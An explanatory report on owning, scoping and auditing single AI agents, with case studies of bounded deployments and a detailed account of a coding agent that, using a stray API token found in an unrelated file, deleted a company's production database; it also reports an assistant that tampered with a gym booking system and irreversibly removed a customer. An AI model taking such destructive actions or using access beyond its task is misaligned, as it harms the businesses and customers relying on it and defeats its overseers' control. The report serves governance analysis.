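# Single AI agents with tools and bounded scope: ownership, monitoring and auditability

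## What a single agent with tools is, and what it means to own and audit one

An AI agent is a system in which a language model works through a task using software tools to look things up or change them, choosing each step based on the result of the last one. A chatbot only writes an answer for a person to use as they see fit, whereas an agent with the right tools can edit a file, send an email or issue a refund itself. Some systems have one agent, and others have several that influence one another. The number matters for governance because someone has to answer for what the system does, and someone has to be able to find out afterwards what it did.

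Researchers have never agreed on one definition of an agent. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven. The oldest, from a 1995 textbook, counts anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors, which includes a thermostat. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study commissioned by the Australian government, uses a narrower definition. It requires a language model and a repeated loop of planning how to make progress on the task, acting with the available tools and observing the outcome. Under this definition, a program that sends each incoming invoice to a model once and files the answer is not an agent, however good the model is, because it has no such loop.

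### The parts, and one task followed through the loop

The model reads and produces text. Everything around it is ordinary software and configuration. The instructions set out its role and limits in plain language. The tools are functions it can call, such as a database query or a payment. The state is the conversation so far, the files and any stored notes that the agent carries from one step or session to the next. The permissions determine what each tool can access and which calls need a person's approval. The harness is the software that runs the loop, turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), written by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) for organisations that deploy agents, also counts logging and monitoring among an agent's usual components.

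A small job shows how these fit together. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) follows Codex CLI, an OpenAI coding agent that runs on the user's computer, through the request "Add an architecture diagram to the README.md" (a README is the file that introduces a software project). The harness first assembles a prompt from the instructions, the tool definitions, a message about permissions (which folders the agent can write to and when it must ask the user), the current folder and, last, the request.

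The model's first output includes a tool call to run the shell command that prints the README. The call is only text that names a tool and its arguments, and nothing happens on the computer until the harness runs the command. The harness then appends the call and the file's contents to the prompt and sends it all back to the model. This cycle repeats until the model outputs a message telling the user it has added a diagram, instead of another call. If the user replies that the diagram is missing something, the harness adds the reply to the same history and the loop starts again.

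According to Bolin, Codex's sandbox, the restricted area in which commands run, covers only the shell tool that Codex provides. Tools from elsewhere, usually connected through the Model Context Protocol (a standard way of connecting agents to tools), have to enforce their own guardrails. This matters to anyone supervising such a system, because a single loop can contain some actions that the harness confines and others that it does not.

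A deployer that wants a full record of the agent's steps has to keep one separately. Codex sends the full history with each request, but a model can take in only so much text at once (its context window). When the history grows past a set threshold, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, part of it encrypted. The agent can carry on working from that version, but an investigator who had nothing else could not read back the individual steps.

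### The definition in symbols

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues at Google and MIT, 2025) defines the loop formally. An agent system is a set of agents *A* in a shared environment *E*, with a communication topology *C* (which agents can message which) and an orchestration policy Ω (how the system combines their work and when it stops). The system is single-agent if |*A*| = 1, which leaves no other agent to message and no work to combine, and multi-agent if |*A*| > 1. A single-agent system has "a solitary reasoning locus", meaning that one instance of a model controls all perception, planning and action in one sequential loop.

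Each agent has a reasoning policy Φ (the language model), an action space 𝒜, a memory *M* and a decision function π, which takes a history and returns an action. The history starts as the task description, *h*₀. Then, at each step *t*:

αₜ = π(*h*ₜ),  *o*ₜ = *E*(αₜ),  *h*ₜ₊₁ = *h*ₜ ⊕ (αₜ, *o*ₜ)

The agent chooses an action based on the history, and the environment returns an observation. The harness appends both to the history, which it shortens if it no longer fits the context window. In the README job, *h*₀ is the request with its surrounding instructions, α₀ is the command that prints the file, *o*₀ is the text of the file, and *h*₁ is all three together.

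A complete copy of the history, with the instructions and any stored memory, therefore contains all the input the model had when it chose an action. An investigator can use the copy to see the inputs and the chosen action, but not why π mapped one to the other. It also follows that an agent with fifty tools is still one agent. An agent that reviews its own draft before sending it is also a single agent because, as Kim and colleagues point out, the review happens inside the same loop.

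Reid and colleagues call a system multi-agent when more than one agent operates and the agents can affect what each other does or knows, whether through a message, a programmed call or a file that both can edit. Two running copies of the same design count as two agents. The definition also covers systems that nobody designed to be multi-agent. If two employees each have an assistant that can rearrange a shared calendar, the assistants can affect each other, so an organisation that thought it had deployed two single agents has a small multi-agent system.

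### Scope is two quantities

IMDA divides an agent's scope into its action space and its autonomy. The action space is the range of things the agent can do, which depends on its tools and the permissions on them. Autonomy is how far the agent decides its own steps, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved. Either can be large while the other is small, as IMDA's example of a software-engineering agent illustrates.

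| | Smaller action space | Larger action space |
|---|---|---|
| **Less autonomy** | Sees lists of files but needs approval to read a particular one; cannot write files or use the web | Browses the web and modifies files, but only with a person's approval at each step or by a fixed procedure |
| **More autonomy** | Searches and reads any file to diagnose a fault; cannot write files or reach external systems | Browses the web, writes code, runs tests and deploys the result independently |

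Kim and colleagues define 𝒜 as every available tool paired with every valid setting of its parameters. Removing a tool, or narrowing what it accepts, shrinks 𝒜. An approval rule leaves 𝒜 unchanged but requires a person to approve the chosen action αₜ before it reaches the environment. An instruction such as "do not touch the customer table" becomes part of the text the model works from and makes some actions less likely, but it neither shrinks 𝒜 nor adds human approval. IMDA therefore advises organisations to prefer access controls that stop an agent from calling a tool over prompts that ask it not to.

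None of this depends on the number of agents. A computer-use agent is one model running in one loop, and its main tool is a browser and a desktop. It can click, type and scroll to do anything a person at the keyboard could do, so its action space is close to unlimited. If nobody has to approve its steps, its autonomy is also close to unlimited.

Keeping bounds tight can be a reason to use more agents. OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that people run through chat apps such as Telegram and Slack. In its advice on deploying OpenClaw, IMDA warns against creating one "all-powerful" agent with unrestricted access and recommends several agents with narrow, clearly defined rules. The reasoning is sound where permissions are concerned. If one agent reads the mail and another handles payments, neither needs the other's permissions, which satisfies least privilege (the rule that an agent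 gets only the access its task needs). But there are then two histories to audit, along with a channel between them. A single agent avoids this trade-off only if its job is narrow, because an agent with a dozen unrelated jobs needs the permissions for all of them.

### Borderline cases

Many products are hard to classify as one agent or several. It helps to ask whether a second model instance chooses its own actions and whether its steps are recorded in the same history. The number of boxes in the vendor's diagram doesn't settle the question.

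A system in which one agent calls another as a tool can still be effectively a single agent. OpenAI's developer guide *Orchestration and handoffs* gives an example in which a research assistant calls a "summarizer" that has instructions but no tools. The assistant stays in control and keeps ownership of the reply. The summarizer takes in text and returns text, so for governance it hardly differs from any other function. That would change if the summarizer had a search tool and a loop in which to use it, because it would then make decisions that the assistant's history records only as a finished result.

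Coding agents that start helpers are more clearly multi-agent systems. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a helper (a "subagent") normally begins with a fresh context, has its own tools and permissions, and returns only a summary to the main conversation. By default, a helper can start helpers of its own, up to three layers down, and up to 20 can run at once. This meets both definitions of a multi-agent system, even though the user typed one request into one window. Claude Code saves each helper's transcript in a separate file and deletes it after 30 days by default, so someone investigating an incident six weeks later may have little more than the summaries. Authority is easier to trace, because no message from any agent counts as the user's approval of a pending action. A user can also withhold the tool that starts helpers, and the agent then does the work in its own loop. Anthropic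 also offers "agent teams", which are clearly multi-agent systems because several instances of Claude Code message one another directly.

A router is the mildest of these cases. One agent reads a customer's query, decides that it concerns billing, and passes the conversation to a billing specialist. OpenAI calls this a handoff, in which the specialist takes control and owns the next response. Although there are strictly two agents, Reid and colleagues, who consulted companies about their deployments in 2026, observed that such systems often have only one agent active at a time and pass on the original context in full. The history is then continuous, and most of what works for governing a single agent also works for the pair. This no longer holds if the router passes on a filtered version of the history, which OpenAI's tools allow. OpenAI's guide also advises developers to start with one agent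 whenever they can, because splitting too early creates more prompts, more traces and more steps that need someone's approval.

### Who answers, and from what evidence

Even a single agent involves several parties. IMDA distinguishes model developers, platform providers (whose services others build agents on), system providers (who build the agent), tool providers, deployers (who put it to use) and end users. One organisation can fill several of these roles. Suppose a company gives Codex to its engineers and connects it to an outside weather service, as in a sample configuration that Bolin prints. OpenAI is the model developer and the system provider, whoever runs the weather connector is a tool provider, the company is the deployer, and each engineer is an end user.

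"Owner" is not on the list. The owner is a person or unit, usually inside the deployer, who answers for the agent's purpose, limits and results. IMDA similarly advises that each agent have a unique identity tied to a human user, a department or a supervising agent, though a supervising agent needs an owner too. Reid and colleagues go further and say that each agent should have an identifiable party who answers for its actions, the business process it carries out and the guardrails around it.

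An owner needs evidence to explain what an agent did. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a company's agent that reads customer records, queries an outside service, drafts an email and sends it on an employee's behalf. The next day, the recipient reports that the email disclosed something it should not have. The company then needs to establish what happened, whether it broke policy, and who or what was responsible. The paper uses three terms to describe what this requires. Accountability is the goal, and means that someone who examines the system can tell whether it kept to the rules and, if it did not, who has to answer for that. Auditability is the property of a system that produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence to make this possible. Auditing is the work of using that evidence to reconstruct the behaviour, check it against policy and assign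 responsibility.

A single agent should be easier to own and audit than a system of several agents. All its decisions come from one loop, so an investigator knows where to look. It has one set of permissions, which an owner can read through and approve. It also has one chronological history, which doesn't need to be reconciled with another agent's. Reid and colleagues even call attribution in a single-agent setting a straightforward matter of record keeping.

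Nian and colleagues find that the three questions cannot be answered with confidence for most deployed agent systems, and that retries, fallbacks and approvals are often missing from the records. Even with only one agent, responsibility can run through a chain of user, agent, add-on skill, tool and outside service. The claim to test is therefore that one loop, one set of permissions and one history make it easier to name an owner and reconstruct events than it is with a team of agents. The claim would be weakened if single agents with named owners proved as hard to investigate as teams, or if their worst failures came from permissions that no owner had read.

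## The Dayos support agent, whose authority depends on risk

Dayos, a Singapore automation company, uses an AI agent to handle its own staff's IT requests, and what the agent may do depends on the request. It can reset a password without involving an engineer. It can work out why two systems have stopped exchanging data, but an engineer has to approve the repair. It cannot touch security settings. IMDA published the case in its framework for agents in May 2026. The case is relevant to whether an owner can know an agent's limits, because Dayos set them for each type of request before the agent went live.

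The agent replaced ServiceNow, a commercial system for managing IT requests, and runs on Hero, a platform that Dayos also sells. The changeover took 45 days and saves $121,000 a year in licence fees.

### Three questions and three tiers

Dayos scored every type of ticket on how bad a mistake by the agent would be, whether the action can be undone, and whether a person could realistically review the agent's work at each step. The scores determine each type's tier, which sets how the agent reasons and how much it may do alone.

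| Tier | Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1:** low severity, fully reversible | 60% | Password resets, access requests, status enquiries | Proposes an action and adjusts it until the user is satisfied; no engineer takes part |
| **2:** moderate severity, partly reversible | 30% | Changes to the accounting categories, corrections to how systems map each other's data, failed connections | Diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve |
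| **3:** high severity, hard to reverse | 10% | Releases of new software, security changes, changes to permissions | Nothing |

In Tier 2, the agent checks logs, queries the connected systems, identifies the probable cause and writes a summary for the engineer. It largely decides for itself what to read, but it cannot make changes on its own. Dayos keeps the agent out of Tier 3 for now, but will reconsider this for specific actions once safeguards such as real-time anomaly detection have been shown to work.

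Dayos checks Tier 1 actions after the agent has taken them. For every action, the agent records how it classified the ticket and how confident it was, and a designated reviewer audits a cross-section of these records "biweekly" (IMDA does not specify whether that means twice a week or every two weeks). These audits can't prevent mistakes, but Dayos accepts that because it considers every Tier 1 action reversible.

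The first of two weak points in this design is how tickets are sorted. People decided which types of ticket belong in which tier, but the agent decides what type each ticket is. "I need to get into the payroll folder" could be an access request (Tier 1) or a change to permissions (Tier 3), and if the agent treats it as Tier 1, no engineer sees it. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), cyber security agencies from five countries advise that designers or operators should decide when an action needs approval, and should not delegate that decision to the agent. According to Dayos' press release *Singapore IMDA defines what qualifies as agentic AI* (2026), Hero blocks unauthorised tool calls whatever the agent's reasoning. That protects the company if the agent cannot use the tools for Tier 3 changes, but not if the same tool grants both routine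 and sensitive access.

The other weak point is the user's confirmation, because the person who confirms the action is the person who asked for it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a "confused deputy" pattern, in which someone with few privileges gets a more privileged agent to do what they could not do themselves. Someone who wants access they shouldn't have will confirm the request. Access is also not fully reversible, since Dayos can revoke it but cannot take back what the person has already read.

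### What Dayos has not reported

Neither IMDA's case study nor Dayos' press releases include an error rate, the number of tickets, how many actions someone had to reverse, how often engineers reject a proposed fix, or what the audits have found. IMDA mentions a designated reviewer but doesn't say who is accountable for the agent as a whole.

The size of the audit sample matters too. Suppose the agent closes 600 Tier 1 tickets between audits and gets 12 of them wrong, an error rate of 2%. A reviewer who reads 30 at random has about a 46% chance of seeing any of the 12. For a 95% chance, the reviewer would have to read about 130. Users will report some mistakes, such as a reset that didn't work, but they are unlikely to report that the agent gave them too much access.

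Even the share of tickets that the agent handles is uncertain. In IMDA's account, Tier 1 makes up 60% of all tickets and the agent handles all of it. But in a June 2026 press release, Dayos (2026) stated that Hero resolves "60% of Tier 1 tickets" autonomously, which would be only about 36% of all tickets if IMDA's Tier 1 figure is right. This may just be loose drafting, though the same release gives precise figures for cost, speed and backlogs. The case is good evidence that a company can design limits of this kind, but it does little to show that they work.

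### Scoring a task by impact and likelihood

IMDA treats risk as a combination of how much harm a failure would do and how likely it is, and lists five factors for each. Access to external systems is on both lists. It raises the impact because the agent can leak data to those systems or disrupt them. The systems can also feed the agent text written to hijack it (a "prompt injection"), which raises the likelihood.

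Dayos' questions cover only part of this. Two are about impact (severity and reversibility), and the third is about whether a person could catch a mistake. None of them covers how likely the agent is to make one. A type of ticket that the agent often gets wrong could therefore sit in Tier 1 as long as each mistake was small and easy to undo, which is defensible only if somebody counts the mistakes.

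The table applies IMDA's factors to two tasks that a company might give to an agent built in-house. IMDA provides no scale or weights, so the ratings are illustrative.

| Factor | Diagnosing a failed connection for an engineer | Paying supplier invoices that arrive by email |
|---|---|---|
| **Impact** | | |
| Tolerance of error | Low risk: a wrong diagnosis wastes an engineer's time | High: a wrong payment loses money |
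| Sensitive data | Medium: logs can contain personal details | High: bank details and contracts |
| Reach into external systems | Low: internal systems only | High: the bank's payment system |
| Scope of actions | Low: reads logs and writes a summary | High: changes records and moves money |
| Reversibility | Low: the engineer discards the summary | High: the recipient may not return the money |
| **Likelihood** | | |
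| Autonomy | Medium: chooses what to check next | High: decides what to pay |
| Task complexity | Medium: several steps to find a cause | Medium: has to match invoices, orders and deliveries |
| Exposure to outside input | Low: trusted internal sources | High: anyone can send an invoice |
| Outside supplier | Low: built in-house | Low: built in-house |
| System complexity | Low: one agent | Low: one agent |

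Only the first task suits a bounded agent. A single agent gives both tasks the same advantages of one loop and one history, but these don't make a fraudulent payment recoverable. The company could still use an agent to compare each invoice with the order and flag mismatches. A named employee could then approve the payment and ordinary software could send it, so the agent would need no access to the bank.

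A score can also go out of date, because whether a person can realistically review each step depends on having enough staff. In *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*, Will (2026) reported that an IT official at the US Department of Agriculture had reached that conclusion about their own department. An organisation that loses its reviewers must reduce its agents' authority or accept that nobody is checking them.

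### Advice only, levels of agency, and permission below capability

OCBC, a Singapore bank, restricts its system to giving advice. Its private banking arm, Bank of Singapore, has to establish where a wealthy client's money came from before taking the client on. The system reads documents such as tax submissions, company reports and property records, and drafts a "source of wealth" memo. It consists of several agents with narrow jobs: extracting information, drafting and checking. According to IMDA, the agents start only when a predefined workflow triggers them and have no authority to make decisions. People review the work at critical points, including after the system assesses the financial documents.

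Bank of Singapore (2025) reported that writing the memo now takes one hour instead of 10 days. It also claimed greater accuracy, but gave no figures. Relationship managers used to go through hundreds of pages themselves. Now they review and refine a draft before sending it to the bank's internal review teams. If the draft leaves out a suspicious payment, a manager who reads only the draft can't notice the omission. An advisory system can't take a harmful action itself, but it can still lead a person to make a bad decision, and that decision will be recorded as the person's.

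The bank has also described the system's limits in different ways. IMDA's case study rules out "self-initiation of actions", while OCBC (2026) wrote that the agent "independently initiates and coordinates tasks" such as extracting information and prompting follow-ups. Both could be true if a workflow starts the process and the agents then choose the steps within it. An owner would need a more exact statement, because investigators often start by finding out what triggered the system.

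MSD, a pharmaceutical company with 75,000 employees, grades whole agents, whereas Dayos grades tickets. It has five levels of agency, based on factors such as what an agent can do, what data it can use and how closely people oversee it. Agents at the lower levels go through a quick approval process, those in the middle go through an established AI impact assessment, and those at the higher levels can require testing and a review of how they fit into the company's systems. MSD does not consider monitoring enough for the highest levels. It is building software that checks agents' actions against policy as they run, and won't enable those levels until the software is in place. By default, MSD also restricts agents that come with outside vendors' products to those products, because the vendors may not have tested them anywhere else.

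MSD's method puts more work into approving the agent, while the Dayos method puts more into approving the agent's daily actions. MSD's method is easier to run across hundreds of agents, but it gives each agent a single level. If most of an agent's work is harmless and a small part is dangerous, that level will either restrict the harmless work or allow the dangerous work.

*Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), by Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil, argues that such schemes often combine two things that organisations should assess separately. The paper gives each system a capability level from C1 to C5 (what it is technically able to do) and an allowed autonomy level from A1 to A5 (what the organisation permits). At A1, a person calls the agent for each small task. At A2, the agent gives advice. At A3, it acts under supervision, and its actions must have a person's approval,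 be reversible or have some other mitigation. At A4, people set goals and constraints but don't approve steps, and at A5 they set only policies.

A system's capability limits its authority, so a C4 system can have at most A4. Reviewers lower the allowed level until the risk is acceptable. If the risk is still unacceptable at A1, the organisation should redesign the system before deploying it.

Zheng and colleagues apply this scheme to two ExxonMobil systems, each made of several agents. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It is capable of C4, but the company holds it at A3 because an unsupervised repair could corrupt other data that depends on it. The other helps engineers interpret about 20,000 oil-field reports a year. It is capable of C3 but may only advise (A2), because a wrong equipment choice is hard to undo once the equipment is down a well. These examples show that reviewers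 can use the scheme to reach a decision. Zheng and colleagues go too far in presenting them as evidence that the scheme is effective, and they leave its evaluation to future work.

The separation is still useful because it prevents a better model from automatically getting more authority. Dayos applies the same principle by keeping its agent away from security changes. The levels are coarse, though. Tiers 1 and 2 at Dayos both fit the definition of A3, even though an engineer approves every fix in one and takes no part in the other.

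### How cautious governments want deployers to be

The strictest official advice comes from the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US. CISA (2026), one of the two US agencies involved, announced the joint guidance on 1 May. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners tell organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and to widen the agents' access and autonomy in stages. They recommend classifying each action by impact, likelihood and reversibility. They add that an organisation may be better off simplifying or dropping a low-value process than giving it to an agent. They would put reversibility and containing risk ahead of efficiency until security practices and standards mature.

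Taken literally, this advice would rule out OCBC's system, which reads clients' tax records, and probably Dayos' password resets. But the same guidance includes controls for high-stakes actions, such as human approval in addition to agreement between several agents, so the agencies do not rule out such actions entirely.

Low-risk tasks are also hard to identify in advance. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated its advice after ABC News reported on an AI assistant that had booked gym classes for its user. The assistant altered the booking system to reserve classes beyond the permitted period. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse this. Booking a gym class would score as low-risk on almost any assessment. The risk came from what the assistant could do to the booking system, so a deployer has to score the actions an agent can take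 as well as the task.

Singapore's approach is more permissive. IMDA advises organisations to weigh risks against benefits, limit the agent's tools and autonomy accordingly, and decide whether they can accept the remaining risk. Payroll is not a low-risk or non-sensitive task, but IMDA's case studies include an agent that runs a company's payroll, up to a ceiling that the human resources director sets before each run.

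IMDA also notes that a deterministic workflow, meaning ordinary software that follows fixed steps, suits some tasks better. Much of Dayos' Tier 1 looks like this kind of task. A password reset, for example, always follows the same steps once requested, and the agent mainly helps by understanding a request written in the employee's own words. A model could interpret the request and pass it to a fixed program, which would check the employee's identity and perform the reset.

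The Five Eyes rule is easier to follow and check, but the Singapore approach is probably more realistic for most companies. That approach requires deployers to know how often their agents fail, though, and Dayos has not published that figure even for a showcase deployment.

### Where bounded agents are in use, and what the limits cost

Most organisations seem to have chosen tight limits. Reid and colleagues, of Australia's Gradient Institute, consulted people from online marketplaces, insurers, financial services firms and agent start-ups in mid-2026, and found two dominant patterns. The first is internal assistants for work such as coding, research and scheduling, where a person can review the output or, for code, software can test it. The second is customer-facing agents with a narrow job and strict guardrails. These agents turn submitted documents into structured data, or they follow a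 handbook to answer queries and refuse when they find no relevant source. Systems of several agents designed to coordinate were rare outside coding. Even most of the start-ups the researchers knew of were selling tightly scoped agents.

This is a snapshot from a small group, since the acknowledgements thank only ten people for the consultations. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), a larger study by Pan and colleagues, had similar findings. It surveyed 306 practitioners and examined 20 deployments in depth. In 16 of the 20, developers had set the sequence of tasks in advance. In the survey, 68% of deployed agents ran for fewer than 10 steps before a person had to intervene, and 47% for fewer than five. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the step counts may be out of date. But teams said they set these limits to keep the agents reliable and under control, which matches what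 Reid and colleagues heard in 2026.

A narrow scope gives an agent less freedom, and Reid and colleagues point out that this also makes it less able to solve problems. A customer service agent that must stick to its handbook will turn away a reasonable request that the handbook doesn't cover. Staff then have to handle the request, or the customer gives up. At Dayos, 40% of tickets still need a person, either to approve the agent's fix or to do the whole job.

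Some of that caution is probably unnecessary, and Dayos could use its own records to find out where. If engineers approve almost every fix for one type of Tier 2 ticket, and later checks show that the fixes worked and were easy to reverse, the agent could start to handle that type alone. A high approval rate wouldn't be enough by itself because, as IMDA warns, it can also mean that people are approving without really looking.

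## The PocketOS coding agent that deleted a production database

PocketOS makes software that car-rental businesses use for reservations, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's production database, the live one those businesses relied on, with a single command. Unlike Dayos, PocketOS had not decided in advance what its agent could do, and found out only when the data disappeared.

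The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Two people have given first-hand accounts. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* about 30 hours after the deletion, before anyone had recovered the data. A few days later, Mahmoud Abdelwahab gave the side of Railway, the company that hosted the database, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

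### The deletion and the recovery

According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine job in staging, a copy of the system for testing changes. It ran into a mismatch in its login details and set out to fix this by deleting a volume, a block of storage on Railway's servers. It needed an API token, a string of characters that a program sends with a request to prove it has permission. The agent found one in a file unrelated to its task.

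The token could do almost anything in the account, but Crane had created it to add and remove web addresses for PocketOS's services and did not know that it could do anything else. The agent used it in a one-line request to delete a volume that held the production database. Railway carried out the request in nine seconds, without asking anyone to confirm it.

The backups were lost too, and the newest copy PocketOS could find was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars, but the rental firms no longer had their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their records from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Railway later recovered the database and, by Abdelwahab's account, all the data.

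### Where the accounts conflict

Crane and Railway agree that the agent used PocketOS's own Railway token, though press reports disagree about whose credential it was. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) adds that the token was long-lived and stored on a developer's machine. *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) instead describes a key for AWS, Amazon's cloud service, and a separate search for the backups, but Crane's and Railway's first-hand accounts support neither detail. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that PocketOS allowed the agent production-level access. Nobody seems to have decided to grant that access, but leaving the token where the agent could reach it had the same effect.

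Crane and Railway disagree about whether PocketOS could have used a weaker token. Crane claims that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning it has unlimited power, and that customers cannot restrict one by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replies that Railway has several kinds of token with narrower scope, and that PocketOS's token had the broadest scope available. He concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious.

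A January 2026 edition of Railway's *Public API Reference* already described project tokens that work in only one environment, such as staging, so Crane is wrong that tokens can't be restricted by environment. His claim that they can't be restricted by operation is stronger. Railway's current guide, *Public API*, lists no dashboard token that can manage web addresses but not delete storage. In the Railway help forum thread *API Token Read Only Access*, mariocodesforfun asked whether the company offered read-only tokens, and another customer wanted them specifically for work with AI agents.

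This weakens Abdelwahab's claim that "the right scope existed". Companies mostly manage web addresses for their live services, so the narrowest suitable token was probably one for PocketOS's production environment. Nothing in Railway's documentation suggests that such a token would have been unable to delete the production volume.

The two sides also describe the backups differently. Crane complains that Railway kept them in the same volume as the data, and Railway's *Backups* warns that "wiping a volume deletes all backups". Abdelwahab says that the deletion made the backups look unavailable to the customer, and that Railway also keeps off-site "disaster backups" for every customer in case of events such as fire or hardware failure.

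Customers had little reason to count on those. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, antjanlaban (2026), in *Postgress volume lost*, reported deleting the wrong production volume through the same API instruction. The customer asked whether Railway had an infrastructure-level snapshot. A Railway employee answered that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour recovery window applied only to deletions made in the dashboard, Railway's website for customers. The thread also shows that the instruction was already dangerous before the PocketOS agent misused it.

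### An agent's real scope

An agent with a general-purpose tool can do whatever the credentials it can reach allow. If *R* is the set of credentials that the agent can read, and *P*(*c*) is the set of actions that a credential *c* permits, then its reach into outside services is

⋃ *P*(*c*), for all *c* in *R*

which means every action that at least one of those credentials permits. The agent's instructions do not appear in the formula. *R* can also grow during a task, because one credential may open a store that contains others.

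At PocketOS, the forgotten token in a single file expanded the agent's scope to every action in the Railway account, so an agent for testing changes could erase the company's live data. The agent could use the token only because it could run shell commands, which can send any request to any service. An agent limited to a few fixed tools might have read the token but could not have used it.

An owner who wants to know an agent's scope therefore has to check more than its prompt and list of tools. The relevant entry on PocketOS's list would have been the ability to run commands. The owner also has to search the machine for tokens, passwords and keys and find out what each one permits.

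### What would have stopped it

The main controls act at different points between the agent's decision to delete a volume and the loss of the data, so none of them would have prevented the decision.

| Control | What it means | What it would have done at PocketOS | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Least privilege** | The agent gets only the access its task needs | The agent cannot open the file with the token | Somebody has to know where old tokens are |
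| **Scoped token** | A token works only for certain operations, projects or environments | Railway refuses the deletion, if the token covers only web addresses | A token limited to production could still delete production data |
| **Expiring token** | A token stops working after a set time | The token has probably lapsed before the agent finds it | The agent may find it in time |
| **Separation of test and production** | Each has its own storage and credentials | The agent has no credential that works on live data | One token that covers both defeats the separation |
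| **Confirmation outside the model** | The hosting service waits for a person to approve through a channel the agent cannot use | Crane gets a message and refuses | People may approve without looking |
| **Delayed deletion** | The service keeps deleted data for a time | Crane restores the volume within minutes | Nobody may notice in time |

A token limited to managing web addresses would have been the strongest of these protections for PocketOS, because it would have protected the database even if the agent had found the file and misunderstood the task. An expiring token gives weaker protection but doesn't depend on anyone remembering to delete it. In an example from Railway's guide for outside apps, a token lasts one hour.

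A confirmation step works only if the agent can't complete it. Crane wants services to require such steps, and his first example is typing the name of the volume. That would slow down a person, but an agent that had already put the volume's ID into a request could probably type its name too. His other suggestions, a text message or an email, are better if the agent can't read the inbox.

Railway chose delayed deletion, and within about a week it had extended the dashboard's 48-hour window to volumes deleted through the API. This was a good choice because it protects every customer against mistakes by agents, scripts and people, without any configuration. It does not protect against commands that erase data inside a database. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, docrocket-mad describes running such a command. The volume itself was still in place,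 so Railway had no deleted volume to restore. A reply in the thread said Railway could do nothing without the customer's own backups.

### Limits in software and limits in prompts

According to Crane, PocketOS had put explicit safety rules in its project configuration, and Cursor's instructions to the model also covered destructive commands. He now regards such instructions as advice to the model and wants the token system and the API to enforce limits.

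In Singapore's framework, published a month after the deletion, IMDA also prefers access controls to prompts, especially for riskier actions. If an agent should only read a database, the tool should give it read-only access. If it has to follow a procedure, the developer should build the steps into the workflow. One reason is that different users tend to write different prompts, while an organisation can define a system-level rule once for everyone. IMDA makes an exception for risks that are hard to capture in fixed rules, such as harmful content, which a model may assess better. An organisation that has only a less reliable limit should add monitoring or human review.

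The rule that the PocketOS agent later quoted shows another weakness of written limits. It prohibited "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked for them. Git tracks changes to code, and a request to Railway is not a git command, so the rule's wording did not cover it. A sensible employee would have understood that the rule's purpose also covered deleting a database. The agent made the same connection in its explanation afterwards, but nothing had forced it to do so before it acted.

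Software limits can also be too narrow. Railway's 48-hour window covered deletions made in the dashboard but not the same deletions made through the API, so the safeguard did not apply when the agent used the API. A limit has to be placed where every route to the action passes through it.

The payroll agent in IMDA's case studies comes closer to this. Its deployer, Terminal 3, uses a credential to specify the payment ceiling for each run and which employee records the agent may use. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks anything it doesn't allow. Salaries and bank details stay inside that hardware, so the agent never receives them.

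For coding agents, which need more freedom, IMDA describes CodeBuddy, a tool from the Chinese company Tencent. By default, CodeBuddy asks a person before it runs a shell command or makes a network request. Users can permanently approve a type of command, but CodeBuddy can ask again if a later command looks riskier. IMDA's example is `curl`, the program that the PocketOS agent used to send its request. With CodeBuddy's defaults, a person would probably have seen the deletion before it ran. But a developer who had already approved `curl` would have depended on CodeBuddy to recognise this request as dangerous.

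### Whose identity the agent used

The PocketOS agent had no identity of its own at Railway. Railway's tokens are "bearer" tokens, which work for whoever holds them. Abdelwahab explains that Railway treated the agent's request like any other with a valid token, whether from a person's command or an automated script.

IMDA's rules for agent identity would have changed this. Under these rules, other systems should be able to verify each agent's identity cryptographically, and the organisation should record whether the agent is acting independently or for a particular user. The organisation should issue and track all agent identities and permissions in one central system, so it can spot anomalies and remove identities it no longer needs. An agent's authority should last only for a set time or session and should not be transferable.

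IMDA adds that people should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. This rule is sensible against the confused-deputy problem, but it would not have helped PocketOS. Crane, the founder, was entitled to delete the database, so the agent never exceeded his permissions. When the user is an administrator, the protection has to come from least privilege, which means giving the agent only the permissions its task requires.

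Railway warns that a workspace token, which covers all of a team's projects, authenticates as the workspace and not as a person. If several employees and their agents share one, the token alone can't be used to tell which of them made a request. Railway's system for outside apps is closer to IMDA's model because the user chooses which projects to share and the app never gets more access than the user has.

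IMDA acknowledges that current identity systems have gaps. Most were built for one individual with fixed permissions, and they work poorly when an agent serves several people with different permissions or starts further agents. PocketOS did not need to handle either case, because it had one agent working on one task. A separate token, valid only in staging, would have identified the agent and kept it away from the live data, provided the agent could reach no other token.

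### Why the confession is not evidence

Crane later asked the agent why it had deleted the database. The agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had "violated every principle" it was given. Crane presents this as a confession "on the record, in writing".

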